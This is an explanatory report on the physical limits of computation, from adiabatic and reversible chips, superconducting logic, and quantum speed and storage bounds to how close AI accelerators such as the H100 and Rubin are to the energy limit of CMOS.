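Much larger savings may be possible. Sandia National Laboratories' *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency* describes simulations of a fully adiabatic design in an older manufacturing process. In the simulations, the design cut energy use per device from more than 10^-14 to 2 × 10^-18 joules per cycle, and it saved more than 99% of the energy even after allowing for the extra circuitry.

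Physical chips have saved less energy. *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip* (Raghav, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip that sorts tiny black-and-white images of arrows by direction. It was more than 95% accurate and used 2.1 to 6.8 times less energy than an equivalent conventional design. But it ran at 1 megahertz, at least a thousand times slower than a modern processor, and could run only the small network built into it.

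Vaire's test chip, Ice River, is much faster. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports that it runs at 500 megahertz and is made in a 22-nanometer process. The article gives the chip's energy-recovery factor, the energy a conventional circuit would use divided by the energy the chip used, as 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder. The adder therefore used 71% of the conventional energy, which fits the roughly 30% saving that Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports from the August 2025 test. Simulations had predicted a factor of 2.

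The adder's result matters more, since an array of capacitors computes nothing. It is also an early result from an unoptimized design. Earley told Clarke, in *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy*, that the company had put most of its effort into the power supply and kept the logic simple. She said that a second chip would concentrate on the logic and aim for competitive speed, power and area. Vaire has apparently not published results from that chip. Its website listed company news up to September 2026 but did not mention it. The company is still far from its goal, which eeNews Europe's *Vaire co-founders discuss adiabatic reversible computing* gives as an AI processor nearly 4,000 times more energy-efficient than conventional ones.

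### Recycling the energy

An adiabatic chip needs a power supply that raises and lowers its voltage in a steady rhythm and takes back charge from the chip. This supply, called the power-clock, usually relies on an inductor, a component that stores energy in a magnetic field. Energy passes back and forth between the inductor and the chip. Michael Frank, who worked on reversible chips at MIT and Sandia before joining Vaire, told Science News that Ice River is the first chip to combine reversible logic with such a supply on board. He said that neither the logic nor the supply saves a meaningful amount of energy without the other.

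The supply has to handle about as much power as the conventional chip would have used, because the logic still charges the same wires. If the supply loses 10% of the energy that passes through it, the total saving cannot exceed a factor of ten, however good the logic is. Sandia designed a supply to recover more than 99.9% of the energy, which would raise that limit to a factor of a thousand.

About a dozen research programs have built adiabatic test chips, but none has led to a commercial product. In *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, DeBenedictis (2026) argues that the main reason is poor inductors. He proposes using kinetic inductors, superconducting wires that store energy in the motion of their charge carriers. They hold more energy in a given area than conventional inductors and can sit closer together. He calculated that one layer of them could supply 425 milliwatts to a chip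 the size of Intel's Horse Ridge, a quantum computer controller that runs at 4 kelvins and uses at most 165 milliwatts. A leading AI accelerator would need hundreds of layers, so kinetic inductors may make reversible logic practical for quantum computers long before they help AI.

Designers of reversible circuits also lack automatic layout software like that used for conventional chips. Thornton's RENESIS converts an ordinary circuit design into a reversible adiabatic one and tries to minimize its energy. On 19 test circuits not used to develop the tool, extra rounds of optimization improved 15 of them, and the median circuit used 91% as much energy as the version the tool produces by default. These figures exclude losses in the power-clock.

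### Superconducting logic and the cost of cooling

Superconducting circuits have no electrical resistance to steady currents, and they switch using Josephson junctions, which are thin barriers between two superconductors. In *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation*, Tang, Ray and Crutchfield (2026) simulated gates made from two coupled loops with four junctions in total. An AND gate that also kept one of its inputs took an average of 53.6 kT of work. This gate loses half a bit of information, so the minimum work is 0.35 kT. At 4 kelvins, 53.6 kT is 3 × 10^-21 joules, or about 7 × 10^-22 joules per junction.

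A refrigerator then has to move that heat to room temperature. To remove heat Q from a circuit at temperature T₁ and release it at temperature T₂, even a perfect refrigerator needs work of

Q × (T₂ − T₁)/T₁.

An ideal refrigerator working between 4 and 300 kelvins needs 74 joules of work for each joule of heat it removes, and real refrigerators need several times more. With ideal cooling, the simulated superconducting gate would use about 2.2 × 10^-19 joules in total. Sandia puts the energy to switch a single transistor in leading chips at around 5 × 10^-18 joules, about 20 times as much, but the extra energy used by an ordinary refrigerator could eliminate most of the gate's advantage.

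Cooling also cannot get around the Landauer bound. Erasing a bit at a low temperature T₁ releases at least kT₁ ln 2 of heat, and the work a perfect refrigerator needs to move that heat to a room at T₂ brings the minimum total to kT₂ ln 2, the same as erasing the bit at room temperature. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, reports on a superconducting memory bit that flips at −269°C using an estimated five times the minimum energy. He notes that refrigeration considerably reduces the bit's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips.

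### Whether the savings would be worth it

David Wolpert, a theorist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that reversible computing still saves energy once a machine has to reset its memory for the next problem. There is a good case for this at the ideal limit. Bennett's procedure leaves the input in memory, and clearing n random input bits releases at least n × kT ln 2 of heat. A perfect conventional machine that turned the input directly into an answer and then erased the answer would release the same total.

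No conventional machine comes close to that ideal, because each of its gates discards information and energy separately. Multiplying two matrices of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, a typical task in AI, takes about two billion arithmetic operations but has only three million input and output numbers. Even if a reversible machine wasted the full switching energy whenever it cleared one of those numbers, it could still save energy on the roughly 670 operations per number. Wolpert's objection is stronger for tasks that require few operations on each piece of data.

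Reversible circuits also take up more space. Thornton notes that carrying every signal together with its opposite roughly doubles the number of transistors. The power-clock charges wires on every cycle, whereas an ordinary circuit spends switching energy only when a bit changes. So an adiabatic circuit that uses a fifth of the energy per charge saves nothing over an ordinary circuit whose bits change once every five cycles.

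Slowness may be the most expensive problem. An NVIDIA Rubin chip draws 2,500 watts, including its share of the power used by the rest of the site, and its electricity costs about $1,750 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Ten reversible chips, each running at a tenth of the speed, could do the same work. If together they used a tenth of the power, they would save about $1,580 a year. To be worthwhile, the nine extra chips would have to cost less than $175 a year each, far less than accelerators cost today. Advocates reply that cooler chips can sit closer together, which saves space and shortens the wires between them. Reversible chips also make more sense where a data center cannot get more power at any price.

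Frank (2021), in *Reversible Computing*, called the technology "the only future for general digital computing," because conventional chips are approaching hard thermodynamic limits. According to slides from Sandia National Laboratories, researchers have "demolished" many apparent barriers, and the remaining challenges are difficult but not insurmountable. Frank's argument is a good reason to work on reversible computing, but it cannot show that the work will succeed, and a 30% saving on a simple adder is modest evidence so far. Thornton expects adiabatic logic to be used in hardware that constantly repeats the same calculation, such as an accelerator's arithmetic units, while conventional circuits handle control.

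## Limits on speed, memory and size

A reversible computer could in principle avoid the heat released by erasing information, but it would still need time for each step, room for its memory and a way to carry signals between its parts. Quantum mechanics, gravity and the speed of light limit all of these. Geometry also limits cooling, because any heat a machine produces has to leave through its surface.

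### How fast a system can change

A bit flips when the system that stores it moves into a state that a measurement can reliably tell apart from the old one. Physicists call two such states orthogonal. In 1998 Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that the move takes a time of at least

t ≥ h/4E,

where h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10^-34 joule-seconds, and E is the system's average energy above the lowest it can have.

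The proof takes a few lines. A quantum state is a combination of components with definite energies, and each component oscillates at a frequency proportional to its energy. The state changes as the components drift out of step. Its overlap with the starting state after a time t is

S(t) = Σ pₙ e^(−2πiEₙt/h),

where pₙ is the share of the component with energy Eₙ. The overlap starts at 1 and has to reach 0 for the two states to be orthogonal. For any x of zero or more, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this to every component gives

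Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S.

When S is 0, its real and imaginary parts are both 0, which leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, or t ≥ h/4E.

A system in an equal superposition of the energies 0 and 2E reaches this limit, alternating between two states. A system that runs through a long sequence of different states can change state at most half as fast, so one joule allows about 3 × 10^33 new states per second. Dividing the energy among many parts does not change this total rate, because two gates that share the energy equally each run at half the speed.

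The energy that limits a computer's speed only has to be present, and the machine can reuse it for the next step. Reilly and Lloyd (2025) estimate in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* that a 5-nanometer transistor uses about 10^-16 joules per operation. If all that energy went into flipping a single quantum bit, the flip could take as little as 1.7 × 10^-18 seconds. A clock cycle at 5 gigahertz is about 100 million times longer. Conventional gates are this much slower because each one moves millions of electrons to change one bit.

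Bremermann (1962), in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*, had arrived at a similar limit by a rougher argument. He imagined a computer that represents each bit by the presence or absence of a packet of energy, and he took the uncertainty principle to mean that reading a packet in time t requires an energy of at least h/t. A mass m contains energy mc², so it could process at most mc²/h bits per second. He rounded this up to 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram, or 2 × 10^50 per kilogram. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running for the age of the Earth, could then process about 10^93 bits. Chess has around 10^120 possible sequences of moves, so Bremermann concluded that no computer would ever be fast enough to solve such problems by trying every possibility.

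He called his limit a conjecture, and critics objected that he had misread the uncertainty principle, which restricts how fast a system changes, not how fast someone can measure its energy. Bekenstein and Schiffer, in *Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information*, judged that later derivations had partly vindicated him.

### How much information fits in a sphere

The limit on storage came from a puzzle about black holes. If someone drops a box of hot gas into a black hole, the entropy of the gas disappears from the outside world, which seems to break the second law of thermodynamics. But a black hole has an entropy of its own, proportional to its surface area, and it grows when it absorbs the energy of the box. Jacob Bekenstein realized that this growth makes up for the loss only if the box's energy and size limit its entropy. In bits, the bound is

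I ≤ 2πRE/(ħc ln 2),

where R is the radius of a sphere around the system, E is its total energy including mc², ħ is h/2π and c is the speed of light. One kilogram in a sphere of one liter, which has a radius of 6.2 centimeters, can hold at most 1.6 × 10^42 bits.

Frank (2002), in *The Physical Limits of Computing*, points out that only black holes are known to reach the Bekenstein bound. A machine with a radius of one meter that reached it would be a black hole with roughly the mass of Saturn. Usable memory needs stable structures, and atoms have few of them. The spin of a nucleus stores one bit, the choice among a few hundred reasonably stable isotopes stores about eight, and the electrons might store a few more. Excited nuclei could hold extra information, but they soon decay and give off damaging radiation. At ten bits per atom, a kilogram of ordinary matter would hold about 10^26 bits,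 16 orders of magnitude below the bound.

Physicists disagree about what the Bekenstein bound limits. Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, accept a version that Horacio Casini proved, which concerns how well measurements inside a region can distinguish matter from empty space. They call the broader reading, a limit on all information, "folklore rather than established fact." To test it, they analyzed messages sent to an accelerating receiver, who can observe only part of space and encounters thermal noise. Ordinary bits and quantum bits obeyed the bound. It failed for "zero-bits," a weaker resource for checking whether a quantum state matches a particular candidate, because their number grew without limit as the sender used more species of particle. The bound held even for zero-bits when it restricted the sender as well as the receiver. A computer that writes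 and reads its memory inside one box is closer to this restricted case.

### How far a signal travels in one step

If one part of a machine has to send a signal to another and receive a reply within a time t, and signals travel at speed v, the parts can be at most vt/2 apart. The fastest axons carry spikes at about 100 meters per second, roughly 3 million times slower than light.

| System | Signal speed | Time per step | Greatest distance for a reply |
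|---|---|---|---|
| Processor at 5 gigahertz | Speed of light | 0.2 nanoseconds | 3 centimeters |
| Brain, at 100 spikes a second | 100 meters per second | 10 milliseconds | 50 centimeters |
| Machine linked by light, at the brain's pace | Speed of light | 10 milliseconds | 1,500 kilometers |

The brain is small enough for its regions to coordinate at the speed it thinks, but with little margin. Axons that carry spikes at 10 meters per second can support this coordination over only 5 centimeters, less than the length of the brain. A much larger brain would therefore have to think more slowly or let its regions work more independently.

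Data centers hundreds of kilometers apart could exchange signals as often as brain regions do. But a processor would go through 50 million clock cycles while waiting for an answer from 1,500 kilometers away. A large artificial system can therefore act as one unit only on tasks that let its parts do a lot of work between messages. A small machine is faster for a long chain of steps in which each depends on the last.

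Larger memories also take longer to access. At a fixed density, the typical distance to a stored bit grows with the cube root of the number of bits, so a memory a thousand times larger takes at least ten times longer to reach. Bremermann's colleague W. W. Bledsoe combined this reasoning with Bremermann's limit, the speed of light and the density of the heaviest materials on Earth to calculate the shortest possible access time for any memory. He found that even a two-bit machine would need about 10^-20 seconds to access its memory.

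### Getting the heat out

Short signal paths favor a compact machine, but a compact machine is harder to cool. A cube with sides of length L that produces p watts per cubic meter produces pL³ watts in total and has a surface of 6L². If each square meter of surface can shed at most q watts, then

p ≤ 6q/L.

Suppose that a computer can shed heat at a rate q of one million watts per square meter of surface. A 10-centimeter cube could then run at 60 kilowatts and a one-meter cube at 6 megawatts. The larger cube has 1,000 times the volume but only 100 times the power, so each unit of volume gets a tenth as much power.

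The heat also has to reach the surface. If the 10-centimeter cube were solid silicon, a good conductor of heat, its center would be more than 200 degrees hotter than its outside. A dense three-dimensional machine therefore needs active heat transport, such as coolant pumped through internal channels. Water that flows at one meter per second and warms by 50 degrees carries away 210 megawatts per square meter of channel opening. If inlets took up a tenth of one face of the one-meter cube, the water could remove 21 megawatts. But the coolant has to enter and leave through the surface, so the heat it can remove still grows with surface area unless the water flows faster or the channels take up a larger share of the machine. Wider channels push the working parts further apart. Designers can instead spread the machine out flat, which gives every part direct access to the surface but lengthens the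 signal paths.

Reversible machines face a milder form of the same limit. In adiabatic circuits, the heat per operation rises in proportion to speed, and Earley (2022) proved that no computer in thermal contact with its surroundings can improve on this tradeoff. If a cube doubles its side, it has eight times as many parts but only four times the surface, so each part may produce half as much heat. Conventional parts, which release a fixed amount of heat per operation, would have to run at half speed, making the cube four times as fast as the original. Ideal reversible parts, whose heat output is proportional to the square of their speed, would slow down only by a factor of 1.4, making the cube 5.7 times as fast.

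### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Seth Lloyd combined these limits in an imaginary "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one liter.

The speed of a one-kilogram computer is limited by its energy. One kilogram is equivalent to 9 × 10^16 joules, which allows 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second at the maximum rate of 4E/h. Operations that cycle through more than two states would run at half that rate. To reach the maximum, the computer would have to convert all of its mass into usable energy. In an ordinary computer, almost all of the energy remains in the mass of the particles and can't be used for computation.

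Lloyd calculated the memory of a one-liter computer from its entropy, which depends on how many states its contents could be in. He treated the contents as pure radiation, which would have a temperature of 590 million kelvins. Radiation with energy E and temperature T has an entropy of 4E/3T, which in this case is 2.04 × 10^8 joules per kelvin. Dividing by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, gives 2.13 × 10^31 bits. This is far below the Bekenstein bound, and adding more kinds of particle would raise it only slightly. Lloyd compared the memory to a thermonuclear explosion. The radiation would press on its container with hundreds of trillions of times the pressure of the atmosphere.

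Each bit could flip about 2.5 × 10^19 times a second. Light would take a third of a nanosecond to cross the machine, long enough for each bit to flip nearly 10 billion times, so distant parts would have to work almost independently.

Errors make the design hopeless in practice. Correcting an error means erasing the record of it, and that information has to leave through the computer's surface. Lloyd calculated that thermal radiation at the computer's own temperature could carry away about 7 × 10^40 bits per second. At 5 × 10^50 operations per second, the computer could therefore tolerate at most about one error in 10^10 operations. Nobody knows how to control matter in this state with any accuracy, let alone that precisely. Even at that error rate, 4 × 10^26 watts would flow through the computer, about as much as the Sun gives off. It would radiate the energy equivalent of its entire mass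 in less than a nanosecond and would need to take in energy at the same rate.

Lloyd also considered squeezing the kilogram into a black hole with a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 meters. It would be just as fast but would hold only 3.8 × 10^16 bits, and a signal could cross it in about the time a bit takes to flip. Physicists would need a complete theory of quantum gravity to know whether a black hole can compute. If it can, this one would have only about 10^-19 seconds to do so before it evaporated.

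### Does energy really limit speed?

Levitin and his colleague Tommaso Toffoli maintained that no computer could get past the energy limit, according to Schenkman's *the ultimate speed limit for computers*. In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, Jordan (2017) accepted the theorem but denied that it limits computing speed. The theorem gives the time a system needs to reach a fully distinguishable state, but he showed that a quantum computer can carry out many operations without reaching one.

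Jordan's machine has a register for data and a clock that tracks how many of the program's G gates it has applied. The clock is in a quantum combination of many readings, spread over a range about as wide as the whole program. Jordan added idle steps before and after the program so that the entire spread starts before the first gate and ends after the last. The spread passes every gate while moving only about twice its own width, so the machine goes through roughly three distinguishable states, however many gates there are: not started, under way and finished. The number of gates per second for each joule grows in proportion to G, with no upper limit. In one worked example, a measurement at the end would find the completed answer at least 88% of the time.

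Sinitsyn (2017), in *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit*, gave a simpler example. A computer receives a long string of 0s and 1s and must rule out either 0 or n as the remainder when the number of 1s is divided by 2n. A single quantum bit, or qubit, can do this by rotating 1/(2n) of a full turn for each 1. If a final measurement finds the qubit in its starting position, the remainder cannot be n, and if it finds the qubit in the opposite position, the remainder cannot be 0. Each rotation covers only 1/n of the way to a distinguishable state, so with n = 1,000 the qubit can process the string 1,000 times faster than a conventional memory under control fields of the same strength.

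Despite these examples, the limit still holds for ordinary computing. A conventional program moves its bits through a series of states that someone could read at any step, and the theorem applies to every change from one state to the next. Lloyd's 5 × 10^50 is therefore a limit for conventional computers but not for every possible quantum computer.

If the forces between the parts of Jordan's machine have a fixed strength, it does more operations per joule as programs get longer, but not more per second. To run ever faster on a fixed amount of energy, it would need ever stronger forces. Jordan left open whether any design could avoid this, and he did not know whether such a machine could withstand noise.

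He told NIST, the US standards institute where he worked, that the density of information and the speed of light allow "more solid arguments" for a limit. An operation on two neighboring qubits takes at least as long as light takes to travel between them. For qubits spaced like atoms, 10^-10 meters apart, that is 3 × 10^-19 seconds, regardless of the energy.

### What quantum computers change

Quantum computers usually save time by taking fewer steps. Grover's algorithm, for example, can search a trillion unsorted possibilities in about a million steps, but most problems have no known quantum speedup this large.

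The individual steps of a quantum computer are not exceptionally fast. Reilly and Lloyd note that quantum gates can reach the Margolus-Levitin limit if the energy in the formula includes only that of the interaction driving the gate. A gate that flips a qubit in 10 nanoseconds needs only 1.7 × 10^-26 joules of this energy, far less than the Landauer bound at room temperature. *Energy Inference of Black-Box Quantum Computers Using Quantum Speed Limit* (2025) proposes using the limit in reverse, to estimate the energy inside a quantum computer from its fastest gates.

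*Quantum Frequential Computing* (Woods, 2024) proposes a different use of quantum mechanics, which would speed up each step of a computation, even in ordinary programs. Woods proved that when a conventional mechanism times and applies the gates, their rate can grow only with the square root of the power, whereas with a quantum mechanism it can grow almost in direct proportion. A hundred times the power would make a computer with the conventional mechanism at most 10 times faster and one with the quantum mechanism nearly 100 times faster. The proof concerns very high power, and Woods does not yet know which physical systems could provide the quantum mechanism or at what power the advantage would begin.

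Quantum mechanics does not relax the other limits. Reading n qubits yields at most n ordinary bits, and qubits cannot carry signals faster than light. Although quantum gates are reversible, correcting their errors is not. According to Reilly and Lloyd, an error rate of ε adds about ε log₂(1/ε) bits of entropy per step, and the computer has to remove that entropy by releasing at least the heat required by Landauer's principle. With one error in 1,000 steps, that is about a hundredth of a bit per step, so even an otherwise perfect reversible or quantum computer would produce heat in proportion to the length of its computation.

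### Which limits come first

Lloyd also estimated how fast a kilogram of ordinary matter could compute without turning into radiation. With one bit on each of its 10^25 nuclei and 10^15 operations per bit per second, it could perform 10^40 operations per second. An NVIDIA Rubin chip performs 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. Even if each FLOP counts as 10,000 elementary operations, the kilogram of matter could be more than 10^20 times faster. If chip speed doubled every two years, closing that gap would take over 130 years.

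Heat would limit a conventional machine to far lower speeds. If each of the 10^40 operations per second erased one bit at room temperature, the kilogram would release at least 3 × 10^19 watts, more than 100 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A machine that could shed one kilowatt would be limited to 3.5 × 10^23 erasures per second, more than 16 orders of magnitude below what its atoms would allow. Signal delays would also limit performance. Each bit could go through 300,000 operations in the time light takes to cross 10 centimeters, so most of the machine's speed would be useless for any task that required its distant parts to exchange data.

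## How close present chips are to their limits

The NVIDIA H100, an accelerator from 2022, uses about 0.52 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per arithmetic operation on 16-bit numbers, according to measurements cited in *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026). That is roughly ten million times the Landauer bound for erasing 16 bits, which is about 4.6 × 10^-20 joules. Engineers can close only part of this gap with the present kind of transistor circuit.

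### Where the energy goes

An operation starts when voltages representing two numbers reach a circuit of logic gates. Transistors in each gate switch on or off, charging or discharging the wire to the next gate. Each time a wire charges and discharges, the circuit loses CV² of energy as heat, where C is the wire's capacitance and V is the supply voltage. Wires on chips have a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimeter, and Ho and colleagues found that this hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. At 0.7 volts, a typical supply voltage, a centimeter of wire uses about one picojoule per charge-discharge cycle.

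The energy needed to send a bit along a wire depends heavily on distance. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 has about 240 nanometers of wire per transistor, which would use only 2.4 × 10^-17 joules. Sending one bit across a whole chip takes about 6 × 10^-13 joules, more than the H100 uses for an entire 16-bit operation.

Reading from memory is even farther from the physical limits than computing is. Reading one bit from the memory chips beside the H100's processor takes 11.68 picojoules, so fetching a 16-bit number takes 187 picojoules, enough for 360 operations. Smaller memories closer to the circuits use less energy. According to *TokenJoule* (2026), reading from main memory takes roughly three times as much energy as reading from the cache that a chip's cores share, and eight times as much as reading from a core's own memory.

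How much this matters depends on how often the chip reuses each number. A language model with 7 billion 16-bit weights occupies 14 gigabytes. To produce one token (a word or part of a word) for a single user, an H100 has to read every weight, which takes 1.3 joules. It uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition, and the arithmetic for all the weights takes 0.007 joules. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) gives 2.24 joules for reading the same weights from LPDDR5, a type of memory common in phones and laptops. If the H100 serves 180 users at once, it can read each weight once for all of them, and the arithmetic then takes as much energy as the reading.

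Multiplying two large matrices allows far more reuse of data. In *Joule is FLOP*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026) measured a multiplication of two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices on NVIDIA's B200, the main accelerator of the generation after the H100. Each number takes part in 8,192 multiplications, and moving data used only 17.9% of the energy: 8.0% for reads from the shared cache, 3.8% for main memory, 3.1% for transfers between the chip's two halves and 3.0% for delivery to the cores.

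### Power density and cooling

In this kind of work, the B200 reaches its power limit of about 1,000 watts and slows its clock to stay within it. The time a task takes is then roughly its energy divided by the power limit, so saving energy also saves time. Liu and colleagues wrote a program that needed 0.6% more clock cycles than the best standard one but used 5.6% less energy and finished 5.19% faster.

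Manufacturers can also raise the power limit if they can remove the extra heat. Tom's Hardware's *AMD says Instinct MI400X GPU is 10x faster than MI300X* lists successive NVIDIA designs at 1,200, 1,400 and 1,800 watts, followed by a planned one at 3,600 watts. The 1,800-watt design is Rubin, the 2026 accelerator. However, *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*, also from Tom's Hardware, puts Rubin's final rating at 2,300 watts.

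The H100 uses 700 watts, and its processor die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, has an area of 814 square millimeters. That is 860,000 watts per square meter. Rubin has two processor dies. If each is as large as the H100's, Rubin uses between 1.1 and 1.4 million watts per square meter. These figures are slightly too high, because some of the power goes to the memory. A 20-centimeter stove ring at 2,000 watts gives off about 64,000 watts per square meter.

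A full rack of 72 Rubin chips needs 227 kilowatts of cooling, according to Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*. Cooling the rack with air would take 19 cubic meters of air per second if the air could warm by 10 degrees. Less than 6 liters of liquid coolant per second can remove the same heat. The coolant, which DataCenterNews describes as three parts water to one part propylene glycol, flows through metal plates mounted on the processors.

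NVIDIA specifies that the coolant can enter at 45°C, which is warm enough that outdoor air can often cool it without a refrigeration unit. NVIDIA told DataCenterNews that conventional cooling towers can use 2.6 million gallons of water per megawatt each year, and that this method cuts that to near zero in favorable climates.

### The limit for conventional chips

Ho and colleagues estimated how many 4-bit operations per joule the best possible CMOS chip could perform. They chose 4-bit numbers because low-precision arithmetic uses less energy and is good enough for many AI calculations. They considered the heat from switching transistors, charging wires and leakage.

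The transistor term is the energy per switch multiplied by the number of switches per operation. Ho and colleagues put the energy per switch at 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules, which is 10 to 350 times the Landauer bound of kT ln 2, or 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at 300 kelvins. The extra energy keeps thermal noise from flipping the switch. They give the bound as 4 × 10^-21 joules, which is the value of kT, but the error has little effect because they took their range mainly from earlier studies. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) puts the minimum for reliable switching at about 100 kT, or 4 × 10^-19 joules, which is within that range.

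The estimate of the number of switches per operation starts from a 4-bit multiplier with 16 AND gates and 12 adders. This multiplier needs 368 transistors, which the estimate reduces to 300 to allow for a better design. Only about a tenth of the transistors in a typical circuit switch at each step, so the minimum is 30 switches per operation. Real chips also need transistors for control. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle. Even if only a third of them serve that arithmetic, that is ten times what a bare 16-bit multiplier needs. The upper figure of 3,000 switches allows for this tenfold overhead and assumes that every transistor switches.

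The transistor bound is therefore

FLOP/J = 1 / (energy per switch × switches per operation),

which ranges from 3.3 × 10^14 to 1.1 × 10^18.

For wires, the corresponding formula is

FLOP/J = 1 / (C × L × N × V²),

where C is now the capacitance per meter, L is the length of each wire, N is the number of wires charged per operation and V is the voltage.

| Quantity | Optimistic value | Pessimistic value |
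|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per meter | 2 × 10^-11 farads, a tenth of today's | 2 × 10^-10 farads, as today |
| Length of each wire | 12.5 nanometers | 190 nanometers |
| Wires per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Voltage | 0.1 volts | 0.6 volts |

Each wire length is five times the spacing between transistors, a ratio Ho and colleagues inferred from the H100. The shorter length is based on an assumed transistor width of 2.5 nanometers, near the limit set by the spacing of silicon atoms.

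Voltage matters most because the formula squares it. In theory a transistor can work at 0.036 volts, but it would then pass only about four times as much current when on as when off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the savings. Studies of real circuits found that energy use is lowest near 0.2 volts, because at lower voltages each operation takes longer and more energy leaks away during it.

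The paper's inputs, shown in the table, give 2.4 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^19 operations per joule, but the paper prints 1.5 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^18. At the optimistic end, each wire would use less energy than kT, so thermal noise would drown out its signal. This has little effect on the combined estimate, because the transistors use most of the energy in such cases.

Leakage looked like a serious problem twenty years ago. With older transistors that leaked 10 nanoamperes each, a chip with the H100's 80 billion transistors would waste 520 watts when idle. In the 2010s manufacturers adopted FinFETs, transistors whose control electrode wraps around a raised fin of silicon. One measurement of their leakage implies a loss of 0.01 watts for the whole chip. Ho and colleagues think it could fall below 0.0001 watts at low voltage, and they left leakage out of their final calculation.

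They then drew thousands of random combinations from the ranges and added the transistor and wire energies for each. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five. Roughly two-thirds of the probability lies between 9 × 10^14 and 2.4 × 10^16. At the central estimate, one operation would use 74,000 times kT ln 2.

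The H100 performs 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule. To compare this limit with the H100, they assumed that a 16-bit operation needs 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. A simple multiplier combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so four times as many digits means 16 times as much work. On that assumption, the limit for 16-bit operations is 2.9 × 10^14 per joule, 207 times the H100's efficiency.

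### Where the chips of 2026 stand

Dividing a chip's maximum speed by its rated power gives an upper estimate of its efficiency. The speeds and power figures below for Rubin come from NVIDIA and Tom's Hardware. Those for the other new chips come from Microsoft's *Maia 200* (2026) and a comparison in Heise's *Microsoft Azure*. The power figures for Google's and Amazon's chips are estimates.

| Accelerator | Watts | 16-bit, trillion FLOP/J | 8-bit, trillion FLOP/J | 4-bit, trillion FLOP/J |
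|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 (2022) | 700 | 1.4 | about 2.8 | not supported |
| Amazon Trainium 3 | 700 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Google TPU v7 | 1,000 | 2.3 | 4.6 | not listed |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | 750 | 1.7 | 6.8 | 13.5 |
| NVIDIA Rubin, at 1,800 watts | 1,800 | 2.2 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| NVIDIA Rubin, at 2,300 watts | 2,300 | 1.7 | 7.6 | 15.2 |

The H100's 8-bit figure assumes that halving the precision doubles a chip's speed, a rule of thumb from Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Rubin's advertised 50 petaflops would give higher 4-bit figures, but that speed depends on skipping values near zero. The chip performs 35 petaflops when it does all the arithmetic. Google has since announced chips that it claims do twice as much per watt as the TPU v7, according to ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*.

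Efficiency is lower for a whole site. NVIDIA's figure of 40,000 Rubin chips in 100 megawatts implies 14 trillion 4-bit operations per joule. Supermicro allows 5 megawatts for 1,152 chips, which gives 8 trillion. NVIDIA probably assumes the chips seldom all run at full power at the same time.

Most of the apparent progress in energy efficiency since 2022 comes from using lower-precision numbers. Rubin performs 11 to 14 times as many 4-bit operations per joule as the H100 performs 16-bit ones, but at 16 bits it is only 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient. The 16-bit comparison slightly understates Rubin's improvement, since its designers favored low precision. At 8 bits it is about three times as efficient as the H100, an improvement of around 30% a year.

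Coarser numbers can't provide many more gains of this kind. Epoch AI notes that common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, leaving little or no room to go further. Training still has some gains to come. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) projected that 8-bit training could be standard by about 2028, but noted that 4-bit training is still hard to keep stable. Chips can also save arithmetic by skipping near-zero values. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes how Rubin does this throughout a language model, and NVIDIA's tests showed little loss of accuracy.

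Rubin could improve by a factor of 240 to 310 at 4 bits, or 130 to 170 at 16 bits, before reaching the central estimate of the CMOS limit. The 4-bit figure is higher than the 207 that Ho and colleagues calculated for the H100, even though Rubin is the better chip. They assumed that going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the energy per operation by a factor of 16, but on Rubin it cuts it by a factor of less than 9, because much of the chip's energy goes to things other than multiplying digits.

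How soon chips reach the limit depends on how fast their energy efficiency improves. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reported a doubling every two years. At that rate, chips would reach the central estimate of the limit in 14 to 17 years. Epoch AI's November 2026 overview repeats the figure of 40% a year but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which corresponds to only 29% a year. At the slower rate, chips would take 19 to 22 years. That rate fits the evidence better, since the overview reports that the B200 of 2024 does about three times as much per watt as the A100 of 2020, a gain of 32% a year. Ho and colleagues cite the same 2.7 years for GPUs measured at a constant 32 bits, which excludes gains from lower precision. Because the limit itself is uncertain by a factor of five, either range could be five or six years shorter or longer.

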